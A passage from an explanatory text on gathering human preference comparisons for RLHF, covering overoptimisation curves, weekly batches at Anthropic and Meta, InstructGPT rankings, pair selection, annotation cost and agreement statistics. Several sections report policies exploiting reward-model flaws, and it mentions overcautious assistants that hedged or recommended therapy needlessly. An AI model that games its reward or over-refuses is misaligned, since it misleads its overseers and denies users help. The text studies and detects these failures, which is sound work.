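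Gao and colleagues also studied *best-of-n* sampling, in which the initial model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For this method, the curve is R(d) = d × (α − βd). They chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the results well.

More comparisons gave better true scores and less overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered this only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The minimum may be higher with human annotators, who are less consistent than the model used in their place.

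Two other results bear on when to collect comparisons. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual precaution against drift, had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier and did not give a better policy at the same distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters also reached its peak true quality at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not over-optimize the reward model sooner, at least in this comparison of two sizes.

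The formula also gives an estimate of what repeated batches are worth. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes:

R = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

With the earlier values, one round to d = 10 gives 0.79, whereas five rounds of distance 2 give five times 1.45, or 7.2. The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the gains add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. Fresh comparisons also help only with the β term, which mostly reflects outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. They leave α unchanged, so any loss caused by random noise in the scores remains. The experiment also doesn't cover cases where the judges themselves are wrong, because it treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition.

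Methods without a separate reward model save a training stage, but training on an old set of comparisons can still make the policy worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed set of summary comparisons, using DPO and two similar methods. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and Gao's formula fitted the curve well. Many runs peaked after a quarter of the data. The smallest model was affected most, and one of the alternatives to DPO declined less than the other two methods.

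### Weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta

The AI company Anthropic collected comparisons in rounds for an assistant with 52 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

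| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

In each round, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model, and trained a new policy against it. RLHF tends to make a model's replies less varied, so they showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

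To test whether fresh data helped or the gains came only from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings. One used 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's replies, and the other used 44,000 split evenly between the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is better evidence than the summary experiment because the amount of data was equal, although it does not separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of the best-of-16 replies. Bai and colleagues also think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would favour the later data.

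Overoptimisation led earlier policies to answer almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. Because crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful replies, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Collecting more comparisons under the same instructions would not have supplied them. The researchers reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers to pick the best reply in future.

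Meta ran a much larger programme for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, or about 100,000 a week. They wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and said how much better their choice was. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions on the results. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on outputs from a new version of the chat model, so the team gathered comparisons from the latest version before each round of training.

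Version 3 was trained only on outputs from version 2 and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best outputs from all earlier versions to the training data, which restored the lost skills.

The comparisons also became harder as the models improved. In Meta's later batches, annotators more often said that their choice was negligibly better or that they were unsure. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the initial model's replies, but only 67% of those between replies from the weekly policies. Developers therefore keep paying for comparisons that tend to give a weaker signal than earlier ones.

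### Practice since 2024

Meta kept this approach for its next models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team collected new comparisons in every round and used harder prompts as the model improved. The team trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. Old comparisons can still help a reward model predict what people prefer, but DPO trains the policy directly and benefits from examples close to the policy's current behaviour.

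*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that developers of production systems rarely go through the three steps just once, because they keep updating the comparisons and the reward model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces RLHF as a sequence but adds that the reward model can go through further rounds.

Some developers now collect no comparisons of their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, uses a reward model that another team had already released and prompts from the dataset that Anthropic released after its 2022 project. The policy generates new answers throughout training, and the reward model scores them without any annotator comparing them. The training is online in the sense that the policy learns from its own current answers, but the human judgements behind the scores are older than the policy.

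Collecting comparisons only at the start takes very little human labour and fits the single-pass description well. The risk is that nobody notices when the scores stop matching what people want. The recipe penalises long answers to guard against one known bias. Its charts for this stage track the reward, the answer length and a reward model's score on held-out prompts. All three could look fine while people's opinion of the answers got worse.

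Another way to save labour is to update the reward model without human annotators. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains it on comparisons between the policy's outputs at different stages, mixed with older pairs labelled by the original reward model. The mixture worked better than either kind of data alone. But if the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model, labels derived from the same two models may well preserve that flaw.

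### Choosing a schedule

| | Offline | Periodic batches | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cost | One round of labelling, or none with a borrowed reward model | A new round for each major version of the policy | Annotators on call throughout training |
| Delay | None once training starts | Days or weeks between rounds | Training pauses whenever annotators fall behind |
| Quality control | Ample time to check answers | Time to check each batch | Poor answers may enter the reward model before anyone notices |
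| When drift becomes visible | Only if someone orders a separate human check | At the next batch | During training, if someone is watching |

Offline collection suits tasks where the first outputs already cover most of what matters, such as adjusting tone, or cases where the policy will not change much during training. For a general assistant, collecting comparisons in batches is usually better. Fully online collection works best when behaviour changes quickly and each comparison takes seconds, as with the Atari clips.

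Whatever the schedule, the clearest sign of trouble is a reward that keeps rising while new human comparisons show no improvement. To test for this, a developer can save the policy at intervals and ask people to compare a recent version's answers with an older version's. If the reward model scores the recent answers in these pairs 2.2 points higher on average, people should prefer them about 90% of the time. If people prefer them only 60% of the time, most of the apparent progress is not real. Around 400 comparisons are enough to measure this percentage to within about five points.

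People and the reward model must judge the same outputs. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model greatly overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the later policies. Much of the gap arose because the scores and the human choices came from different sets of conversations.

Other checks take less labour but are weaker. Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, using one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Meta checked its policies against a more general reward model trained on public data and found no such gap. It suggested that the regular updates may have prevented one, but its main reward models had also been trained partly on public data, so they could have made some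 of the same mistakes as the general model. Meta's other check took almost no extra work. It included both the old and the new policy in the next batch, so the annotators' ordinary work showed which was better.

Even a fresh human check has a limit. GPT-2's copied summaries would have passed it easily, because the annotators really did prefer them.

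## How many comparisons to collect, and which ones

Developers have trained reward models on from a few hundred to more than a million comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used human rankings of answers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also uses human rankings. The reward model in *RightDiff* (2026) learned from pairs in four public collections. The table lists these projects alongside the earlier ones.

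| Project | Year | Who judged what | Published count | Pairs this gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Mostly contractors, choosing between two clips | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | the same |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Hired workers, picking the best of four texts | up to 60,000 per task | up to 180,000 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Annotators, choosing between two summaries | 64,832 | 64,832 |
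| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 40 contractors, ranking four to nine answers | 33,207 prompts | 199,000 to 1.2 million |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | Crowdworkers, choosing between two replies | 118,000 for helpfulness, 44,000 for red-teaming | 162,000 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Annotators, choosing between two replies | 1,418,091 | 1,418,091 |
| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* | 2025 | Annotators, ranking three answers | 150,000 prompts | 450,000 |
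| *RightDiff* | 2026 | Existing collections, partly human-labelled | about 109,000 pairs | 109,000 |

The counts grew partly because the tasks became broader. A reward model for one Atari game has to recognise one kind of success, whereas a chatbot's reward model has to score answers to almost any question. The counts also measure different things, since a person who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairs, while a person who chooses between two produces one.

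### InstructGPT: ranking several answers at once

OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could continue a text fluently but often didn't do what the user had asked. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To screen candidates, the researchers checked how often they agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough pass mark of 75%. They also graded replies that the candidates wrote to delicate prompts. The researchers kept the team small so that they could work closely with it, and answered questions in a shared chat room.

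The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. They then ranked the resulting models' answers to 33,207 prompts. Customers trying out earlier versions of the model had submitted 26,584 of these prompts, and the contractors had written the other 6,623. The median prompt was 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The last stage, reinforcement learning against the reward model, used 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels.

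For each prompt in the ranking task, a contractor put four to nine answers in order. K answers give K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues don't publish the total number of pairs, but say it was an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts.

Ranking nine answers saves reading time because the contractor reads the prompt and each answer only once, whereas comparing them in 36 separate pairs would mean reading 72 answers.

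But the 36 pairs give the reward model much less information than 36 separate judgements would. If a contractor puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a ranking contains at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5, bits of information. Thirty-six unrelated choices between two answers could contain up to 36 bits. One mistake can also affect many pairs. A contractor who puts the worst answer first gets eight pairs wrong, and one who misunderstands the prompt could get most of them wrong.

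This caused a practical problem in training. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model *overfitted* after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training data too closely and predicted new comparisons worse. Each answer belonged to as many as eight pairs, so one pass could adjust the network on the same answer eight times. The researchers fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. For nine answers, the loss is:

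loss = −(1/36) × Σ ln σ(r_preferred − r_other)

The sum runs over the 36 pairs, *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, and σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The network now scores each answer once, and training adjusts it once, using the average over all the pairs. Dividing by 36 also gives a prompt with nine answers the same weight as a prompt with four. The number of prompts is therefore a better measure of this dataset's size than the number of pairs, though it understates how much information each ranking contains.

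This amount of data was enough for a large improvement. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons, which covers the most prompts for a given budget but hides disagreements. To check whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, they divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the groups it was trained on and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. A team of 40 therefore seems large enough for a reward model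 to learn what similar people prefer under the same instructions. The test did not cover people unlike the contractors, who were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia.

More rankings would not have fixed every fault either. The researchers had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. More rankings under the same instructions would probably have reinforced the hedging.

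### What more data improves

RLHF needs comparisons to train the reward model and prompts to train the policy. Only the comparisons need annotators, but people sometimes confuse the two kinds of data when they discuss whether RLHF benefits from "more data".

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that adding newly collected prompts made the policy worse.

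The added prompts had no human labels, so neither result measures the value of extra human comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the 2024 study as evidence that RLHF gains little from substantially more preference data.

Hou and colleagues found that a reward model kept improving as they added training data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and tested the reward model by having it pick the best of 4 or 64 solutions that a language model had written. Performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. More solutions per question also helped, but for the same total number of solutions, more questions helped more. However, the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which of two answers a person preferred. Human preferences are noisier, so returns may well diminish sooner.

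The same study found some sign of this. A 32-billion-parameter reward model generally trained better policies for reasoning tasks than a 9-billion-parameter one, but the smaller reward model did better on a test of general conversation. The researchers suggest that the larger one had fitted noise in the human preferences. Larger policies also gained less from RLHF. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

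The clearest lesson for planning a collection is to spread the judgements over many different prompts. This counts somewhat against InstructGPT's long rankings. They use a contractor's reading time efficiently, but a team that ranks nine answers to each prompt will get through fewer prompts than one that compares two.

### Matching 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000

Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, asked how much further each comparison could go if the algorithm chose it well. They trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two answers for each. They compared four algorithms:

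| Algorithm | When the models learn from new choices | Which two answers it sends for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the choices are in | Two answers from the initial model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices, retraining both models from the start | Two answers from the latest policy |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two of the current policy's 16 answers, at random |
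| Information-directed exploration | After every 64 choices | The two of 16 answers whose comparison should be most informative |

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The team prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the policy's training signal. That signal is the predicted probability that people prefer an answer, minus one half. If the reward model gives answer A a 75% chance of beating answer B, A gets +0.25 and B gets −0.25. With a nudge of 0.01, A would get +0.26 and B −0.24, so training would encourage A slightly more than it discouraged B. Without the nudge, the team had to stop early or make the policy learn more slowly, and both gave worse results.

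To find informative pairs, the algorithm needs an estimate of where the reward model is uncertain, which a single model's prediction doesn't provide. A prediction of 50% may mean that people are evenly split, or that the model has too little data to predict their choice. The researchers therefore added 100 small networks on top of the main one. Each combines a part with fixed random values and a part that learns from the choices. The random parts make the networks' predictions differ at first, and the predictions converge only where the data support it. The added networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

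Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. For each pair, all 100 networks predict the probability that the annotator will choose one answer over the other, and the algorithm selects the pair whose predictions vary most. If half the networks predict 90% and the other half 10%, the annotator's choice will show which half is wrong. If all 100 predict 50%, the variance is zero and the algorithm selects another pair.

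One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The algorithm ranked a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative of the 120, and a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative.

Information-directed exploration took fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that the offline algorithm reached after 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the initial model's, over 1,000 prompts kept out of training. This tenfold reduction in choices is considerably larger than the two- to fivefold reductions the researchers found in earlier work.

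However, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, made all of these choices in place of human annotators. It was trained on human feedback, and the researchers hoped that its size would make its choices about as complex as people's. But its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learning algorithms also assume. Real annotators depart from that formula, disagree with one another and get tired.

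The same Gemini-based model also calculated the win rates. If a policy produced answers that this model overrated, its measured win rate would rise even if people liked the answers less. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm learns that model's preferences with a tenth of the data, but not whether people would prefer the resulting answers or whether the saving would be as large with human annotators.

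The paper's most striking figure is a projection that 1 million choices would match 1 billion offline, a thousandfold saving. To get it, the researchers fitted this curve to each algorithm's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here *w* is the win rate after *n* choices, and *a* and *b* are numbers that differ between algorithms. The win rate approaches 100% as *n* grows, and it gets there faster when *b* is higher. The thousandfold figure is very sensitive to *b*. For the new algorithm to match 200,000 offline choices with 20,000, and 1 billion with 1 million, its *b* has to be about 2.2 times that of the offline algorithm, because its choices increase 50-fold while the offline choices increase 5,000-fold. If the true ratio were 1.8, a million choices would match about 230 million offline, a 230-fold reduction instead of a 1,000-fold one. The offline curve also has to hold for 5,000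 times as many choices as the 200,000 in the experiment. The thousandfold reduction is therefore a guess about what would happen far outside the data, although the tenfold reduction was measured, with a simulated annotator.

The tenfold saving makes annotation harder to organise. The algorithm updates both models after every 64 choices, so 20,000 choices take more than 300 rounds. Each round has to wait for human annotators, whereas a simulated annotator answers immediately.

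### Choosing pairs can also backfire

The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues also kept only the one in ten generated pairs on which its reward models disagreed most. In tests with error-free simulated choices, this gave worse results on some tasks than picking pairs at random. The researchers called their method a crude approximation and suggested estimating the value of the information in each answer instead.

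Three models give only a rough estimate of uncertainty, so some of their disagreement will be due to chance. They may also disagree most about odd behaviour that the trained policy will rarely produce. Random selection at least gives a representative sample of the policy's current behaviour.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, show how much the selection rule matters when the budget is very small. They allowed 60 comparisons per task on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and navigating a maze. They tried five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, each with three rules for choosing pairs. Only one rule, *information gain*, did at least as well as random selection with all five:

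information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the *entropy* of a prediction in bits, which is 1 for a prediction of 50% and falls to 0 as the prediction approaches certainty. Suppose one model predicts 90% and another 10%. Their average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50%, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. A simpler rule that picks the pair whose average prediction has the highest entropy scores both cases the same, and may use up comparisons on pairs that every model puts near 50%.

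These comparisons were also simulated. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted the workers' choices well. They attribute this to differences between annotators, since their method assumes a single person with one set of preferences. Their reward models were tiny compared with language models, and they say it is unclear whether the method would work at that scale. Policies trained on the different reward models also performed similarly, so better predictions of preferences did not clearly improve behaviour.

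Developers can also change which answers are compared. A common method is to generate N answers and pair the best one with either a random one or the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse how large N should be. With two answers, there is a 19% chance that the best is in the top tenth of everything the model might write. With 16, the chance is 81%. A larger N therefore gives clearer contrasts, and each comparison teaches the reward model more. But the comparisons then mostly involve very good answers, and too few are between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the main expense. Their theory assumes a judge who always finds the best of the N answers. A person would have to read all of them to do this, so a larger N can reduce the number of labels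 needed without saving much human time.

*RightDiff* selected pairs after they had been labelled. The developers first trained the reward model on 50,000 pairs. For reinforcement learning, they then chose 5,000 pairs that the model judged correctly between two and six times out of eight. This concentrates training on pairs the model can still learn from, but the pairs left out still had to be labelled.

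### Stretching 500 labels

Another approach is to collect a few hundred human labels and use them to train a model that labels a much larger set. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) proposes this for groups whose preferences differ from the mainstream and who could never supply 50,000 comparisons. As a language model reads an answer, it produces internal numbers called *activations*. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that weights and adds up these numbers, to recognise the preferred answers in 500 labelled pairs. The probe then labelled 50,000 more pairs, and the language model trained on those using DPO and similar methods.

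On Anthropic's dataset, the probe agreed with the human labels only about 57% to 62% of the time. Even so, four of the five language models did better when trained with DPO on the probe's 50,000 labels than on the 500 original ones. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the judge preferred the version trained on the probe's labels in 47% of comparisons and the version trained on the original labels in 29%, and the rest were ties.

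The probe method lost its advantage once developers had somewhat more human data. For four of the five models, training on 2,500 human labels beat it, but training on 1,000 did not. For those models, 500 labels with the probe method were therefore worth between 1,000 and 2,500 without it, or two to five times as many. An AI model judged nearly all of these results, but a small check with four human annotators showed the same general pattern.

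### When each comparison takes hours

All of these methods reduce the number of comparisons, but a developer pays for annotators' time, which may not fall as much, even when the texts are short. In another example from Asghari and colleagues, the least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences, while the most informative pair was two answers about four times as long. An algorithm that looks for informative pairs may therefore give annotators more to read.

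The difference becomes much larger when the system does long pieces of work. The 5,500 clip comparisons for an Atari game, at four seconds each, take 22,000 seconds, or about six hours. Now suppose that a system writes software, and each task would take a skilled programmer an eight-hour day. Suppose also that checking a solution takes a tenth of the time needed to write it. This is an assumption, since some faults are obvious and others take longer to find than the program took to write. An annotator would need 0.8 hours for each solution and 1.6 hours to compare two:

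50,000 comparisons × 1.6 hours = 80,000 hours

At 2,000 hours a year, that is 40 person-years of work by people who can review professional software. A tenfold saving in comparisons would bring it down to four person-years. If the tasks then grew from one day to ten, the total would be back at 40:

| Work being judged | Comparisons | Time per comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari clips | 5,500 | 4 seconds | 6 hours |
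| One-day software tasks | 50,000 | 1.6 hours | 40 person-years |
| One-day software tasks | 5,000 | 1.6 hours | 4 person-years |
| Ten-day software tasks | 5,000 | 16 hours | 40 person-years |

Ranking would help somewhat. An annotator could check nine one-day solutions in 7.2 hours and put them in order, which gives at most 18.5 bits of information. It would take at least 19 separate comparisons, or about 30 hours, to get as much. But this assumes the annotator can keep nine large programs in mind, and ranking again means covering fewer tasks.

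Frequent updates become harder to arrange. With 64 comparisons per round, 5,000 comparisons take 78 rounds. Even if 64 programmers worked at the same time, they would need about 125 hours, or three working weeks. Training would repeatedly pause until they finished. For ten-day tasks, it would take more than seven months of working time.

In 2017, the researchers kept comparisons short by cutting behaviour into clips. Software work is harder to divide this way, because a poor design decision in the first hour may cause no visible trouble until the end.

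As comparisons get slower, it may also make sense to spend part of the budget on finding correct answers. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between correct answers and cheaper judgements about which of two AI outputs is closer to correct. It deals with estimating statistical quantities, not RLHF. It shows that some correct answers are always necessary, because without them the estimate can remain wrong however many comparisons are available. Whether comparisons are worth adding depends on how much information they provide for their cost, so they become less attractive as the cost of checking two outputs approaches the cost of solving the task.

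The number of comparisons can therefore fall while the total human effort rises. In the software example, the total depends heavily on how long checking is assumed to take. Collecting 50,000 comparisons would take four person-years if a reviewer needed only 1% of the time it takes to do the task, and 200 person-years if the reviewer needed 50%.

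## Measuring how reliable the comparisons are

A developer using comparisons also needs to know how reliable they are. Annotators misread answers, lose concentration, apply standards the developer did not intend, and sometimes hand the work to a chatbot. The reward model learns from the resulting choices just as it does from careful ones.

Some mistakes are random. A tired annotator is about as likely to err in favour of one output as the other, so these mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A *shared error* is a mistake that most annotators make in the same direction, such as preferring whichever answer sounds more confident, and adding annotators does not remove it. The usual checks measure how often annotators agree, which reveals random error fairly well but can miss shared error completely, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other.

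### Repeated items and known answers

To measure agreement, a developer gives some of the same comparisons to several annotators, ideally without telling them which ones. Stiennon and colleagues sent most comparisons to one person each, but drew 10% to 20% of every annotator's comparisons from a shared pool. If the true agreement rate is around 73%, about 300 repeated comparisons are enough to measure it to within five percentage points, and about 840 to within three.

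Developers also insert items with known answers. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had people rate chatbot replies in everyday conversations. As tests, they mixed in random replies and reworded versions of the human scriptwriter's replies. Annotators correctly gave the random replies the lowest marks and the reworded ones the highest. Items this easy identify annotators who click without reading, but not those who judge close calls poorly. Harder test items need answers from researchers or experts, so an annotator's score on them measures agreement with those people.

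Annotators' standards can also shift during a long project. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same baseline model. Because the sources stayed the same, a change in how often annotators preferred the model's summaries would probably have meant that their standards had changed. That rate stayed roughly constant.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

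The *agreement rate* is the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same output. It can look better than it is, since two people choosing between two outputs at random would agree about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement rate, and P_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator picks each option. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

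Two of the researchers behind *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) judged the same 50 pairs of answers, each containing one answer from a trained model and one reference answer. They agreed on 80% of the pairs. Their published figures imply an expected agreement of about 52%, which is what would result if each of them had preferred the trained model's answer 60% of the time:

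P_e = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

Their agreement was therefore 58% of the way from chance to perfect. When the same two people compared 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21.

Fifty pairs are too few to measure agreement precisely. The margin of error on the 80% is about 11 points, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.81. The 60% on summaries is consistent with both annotators choosing at random. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends publishing such ranges alongside the agreement figures. James also warns against fixed cut-offs for "moderate" or "substantial" agreement, since kappa depends on the task and on how common each label is.

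Suppose two annotators each mark 95% of a chatbot's answers as safe and agree on 92% of them. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. Correcting for chance matters for safety labels because one label is often rare. It matters much less for comparisons if the software shuffles which output appears on the left, because each side then wins about half the time. Chance agreement is then close to 50%, and kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one. For example, an agreement rate of 72.6% gives a kappa of 0.45.

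Cohen's kappa covers two annotators who judge the same items. For larger teams in which each person judges only some items, researchers often use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

### What the published rates imply

Annotators in RLHF projects usually agree with each other 60% to 80% of the time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), included in the table, crowdworkers gave either one overall preference or separate judgements of helpfulness and safety.

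| Source | Who was compared | Agreement rate | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | Two of the researchers | 60% | 72% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | Crowdworkers | 61.7% | 74% |
| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic, 2022) | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% | 75% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | Crowdworkers | 66.5% | 79% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | Crowdworkers | 69.0% | 81% |
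| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators | 72% | 83% |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Contractors who produced the training data | 72.6% | 84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Separate contractors, not screened | 77.3% | 87% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | Two of the researchers | 80% | 89% |

The last column assumes that every comparison has a right answer, that annotators are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators who are each right with probability *p* agree when both are right or both are wrong:

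agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for *p* gives:

p = ½ × [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)]

For an agreement rate of 72.6%, the square root is 0.672 and *p* is about 84%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because a mistake by only one person makes the two disagree.

Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with researchers 63% of the time, which implies 75% accuracy only if the researchers were no more accurate than the crowdworkers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers' accuracy would be about 66%, and if the researchers were always right, it would be 63%.

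The other figures are optimistic too, because some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose InstructGPT's contractors all chose correctly on the clearest 45% of comparisons and guessed on the rest. They would still agree with each other about 72.6% of the time, but their accuracy would be about 72.6% instead of 84%.

It is also risky to rank projects by these rates because their comparisons differ in difficulty. In the summary project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. Easier pairs might explain why InstructGPT's unscreened contractors agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did, though Ouyang and colleagues do not give a reason. Projects also treat near-ties differently. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person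 was indifferent, which raises the agreement rate.

A reward model can match annotators' choices more often than the annotators agree with each other. InstructGPT's reward model predicted 72.4% of its contractors' choices, almost exactly the contractors' own agreement rate. But if the contractors were right 84% of the time, a reward model that always picked the better answer would match 84% of their choices, so InstructGPT's would still have room to improve.

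Annotators can also disagree because the question is hard to answer consistently. Ziegler and colleagues found that even they struggled to be consistent when choosing the best of four summaries with different faults. One summary might leave out the main point while another gets a name wrong, and instructions can't cover how to weigh every such pair of faults. They suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, since two people may accept each other's criticisms even if they disagree about which is more serious. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was five to seven points higher when crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, which supports asking narrower questions.

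### How many votes it takes

If errors are random, a developer can reduce them by asking several people and taking the majority's choice. *Hoeffding's bound*, a standard result in probability, limits how often a majority of *n* independent voters will be wrong if each is right with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half:

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp[−2n(p − ½)²]

To be 95% confident in the majority, set the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives:

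n = ln 20 / [2(p − ½)²] ≈ 1.5 / (p − ½)²

| Accuracy of one annotator | Votes that guarantee 95% confidence | Votes actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 13 | 5 |
| 75% | 24 | 9 |
| 60% | 150 | about 65 |
| 55% | 600 | about 270 |
| 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The bound is cautious because it holds for any independent votes of this kind, so the exact numbers are less than half as large. When accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, its advantage over guessing halves and the number of votes needed roughly quadruples in both columns.

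If annotators pick the better output less than 50% of the time, majority voting makes the result less accurate. When each annotator is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among nine is right 27% of the time, and a vote among 101 only 2%. Annotators can fall below 50% only if something systematically draws them to the worse output, since random guessing would be right half the time.

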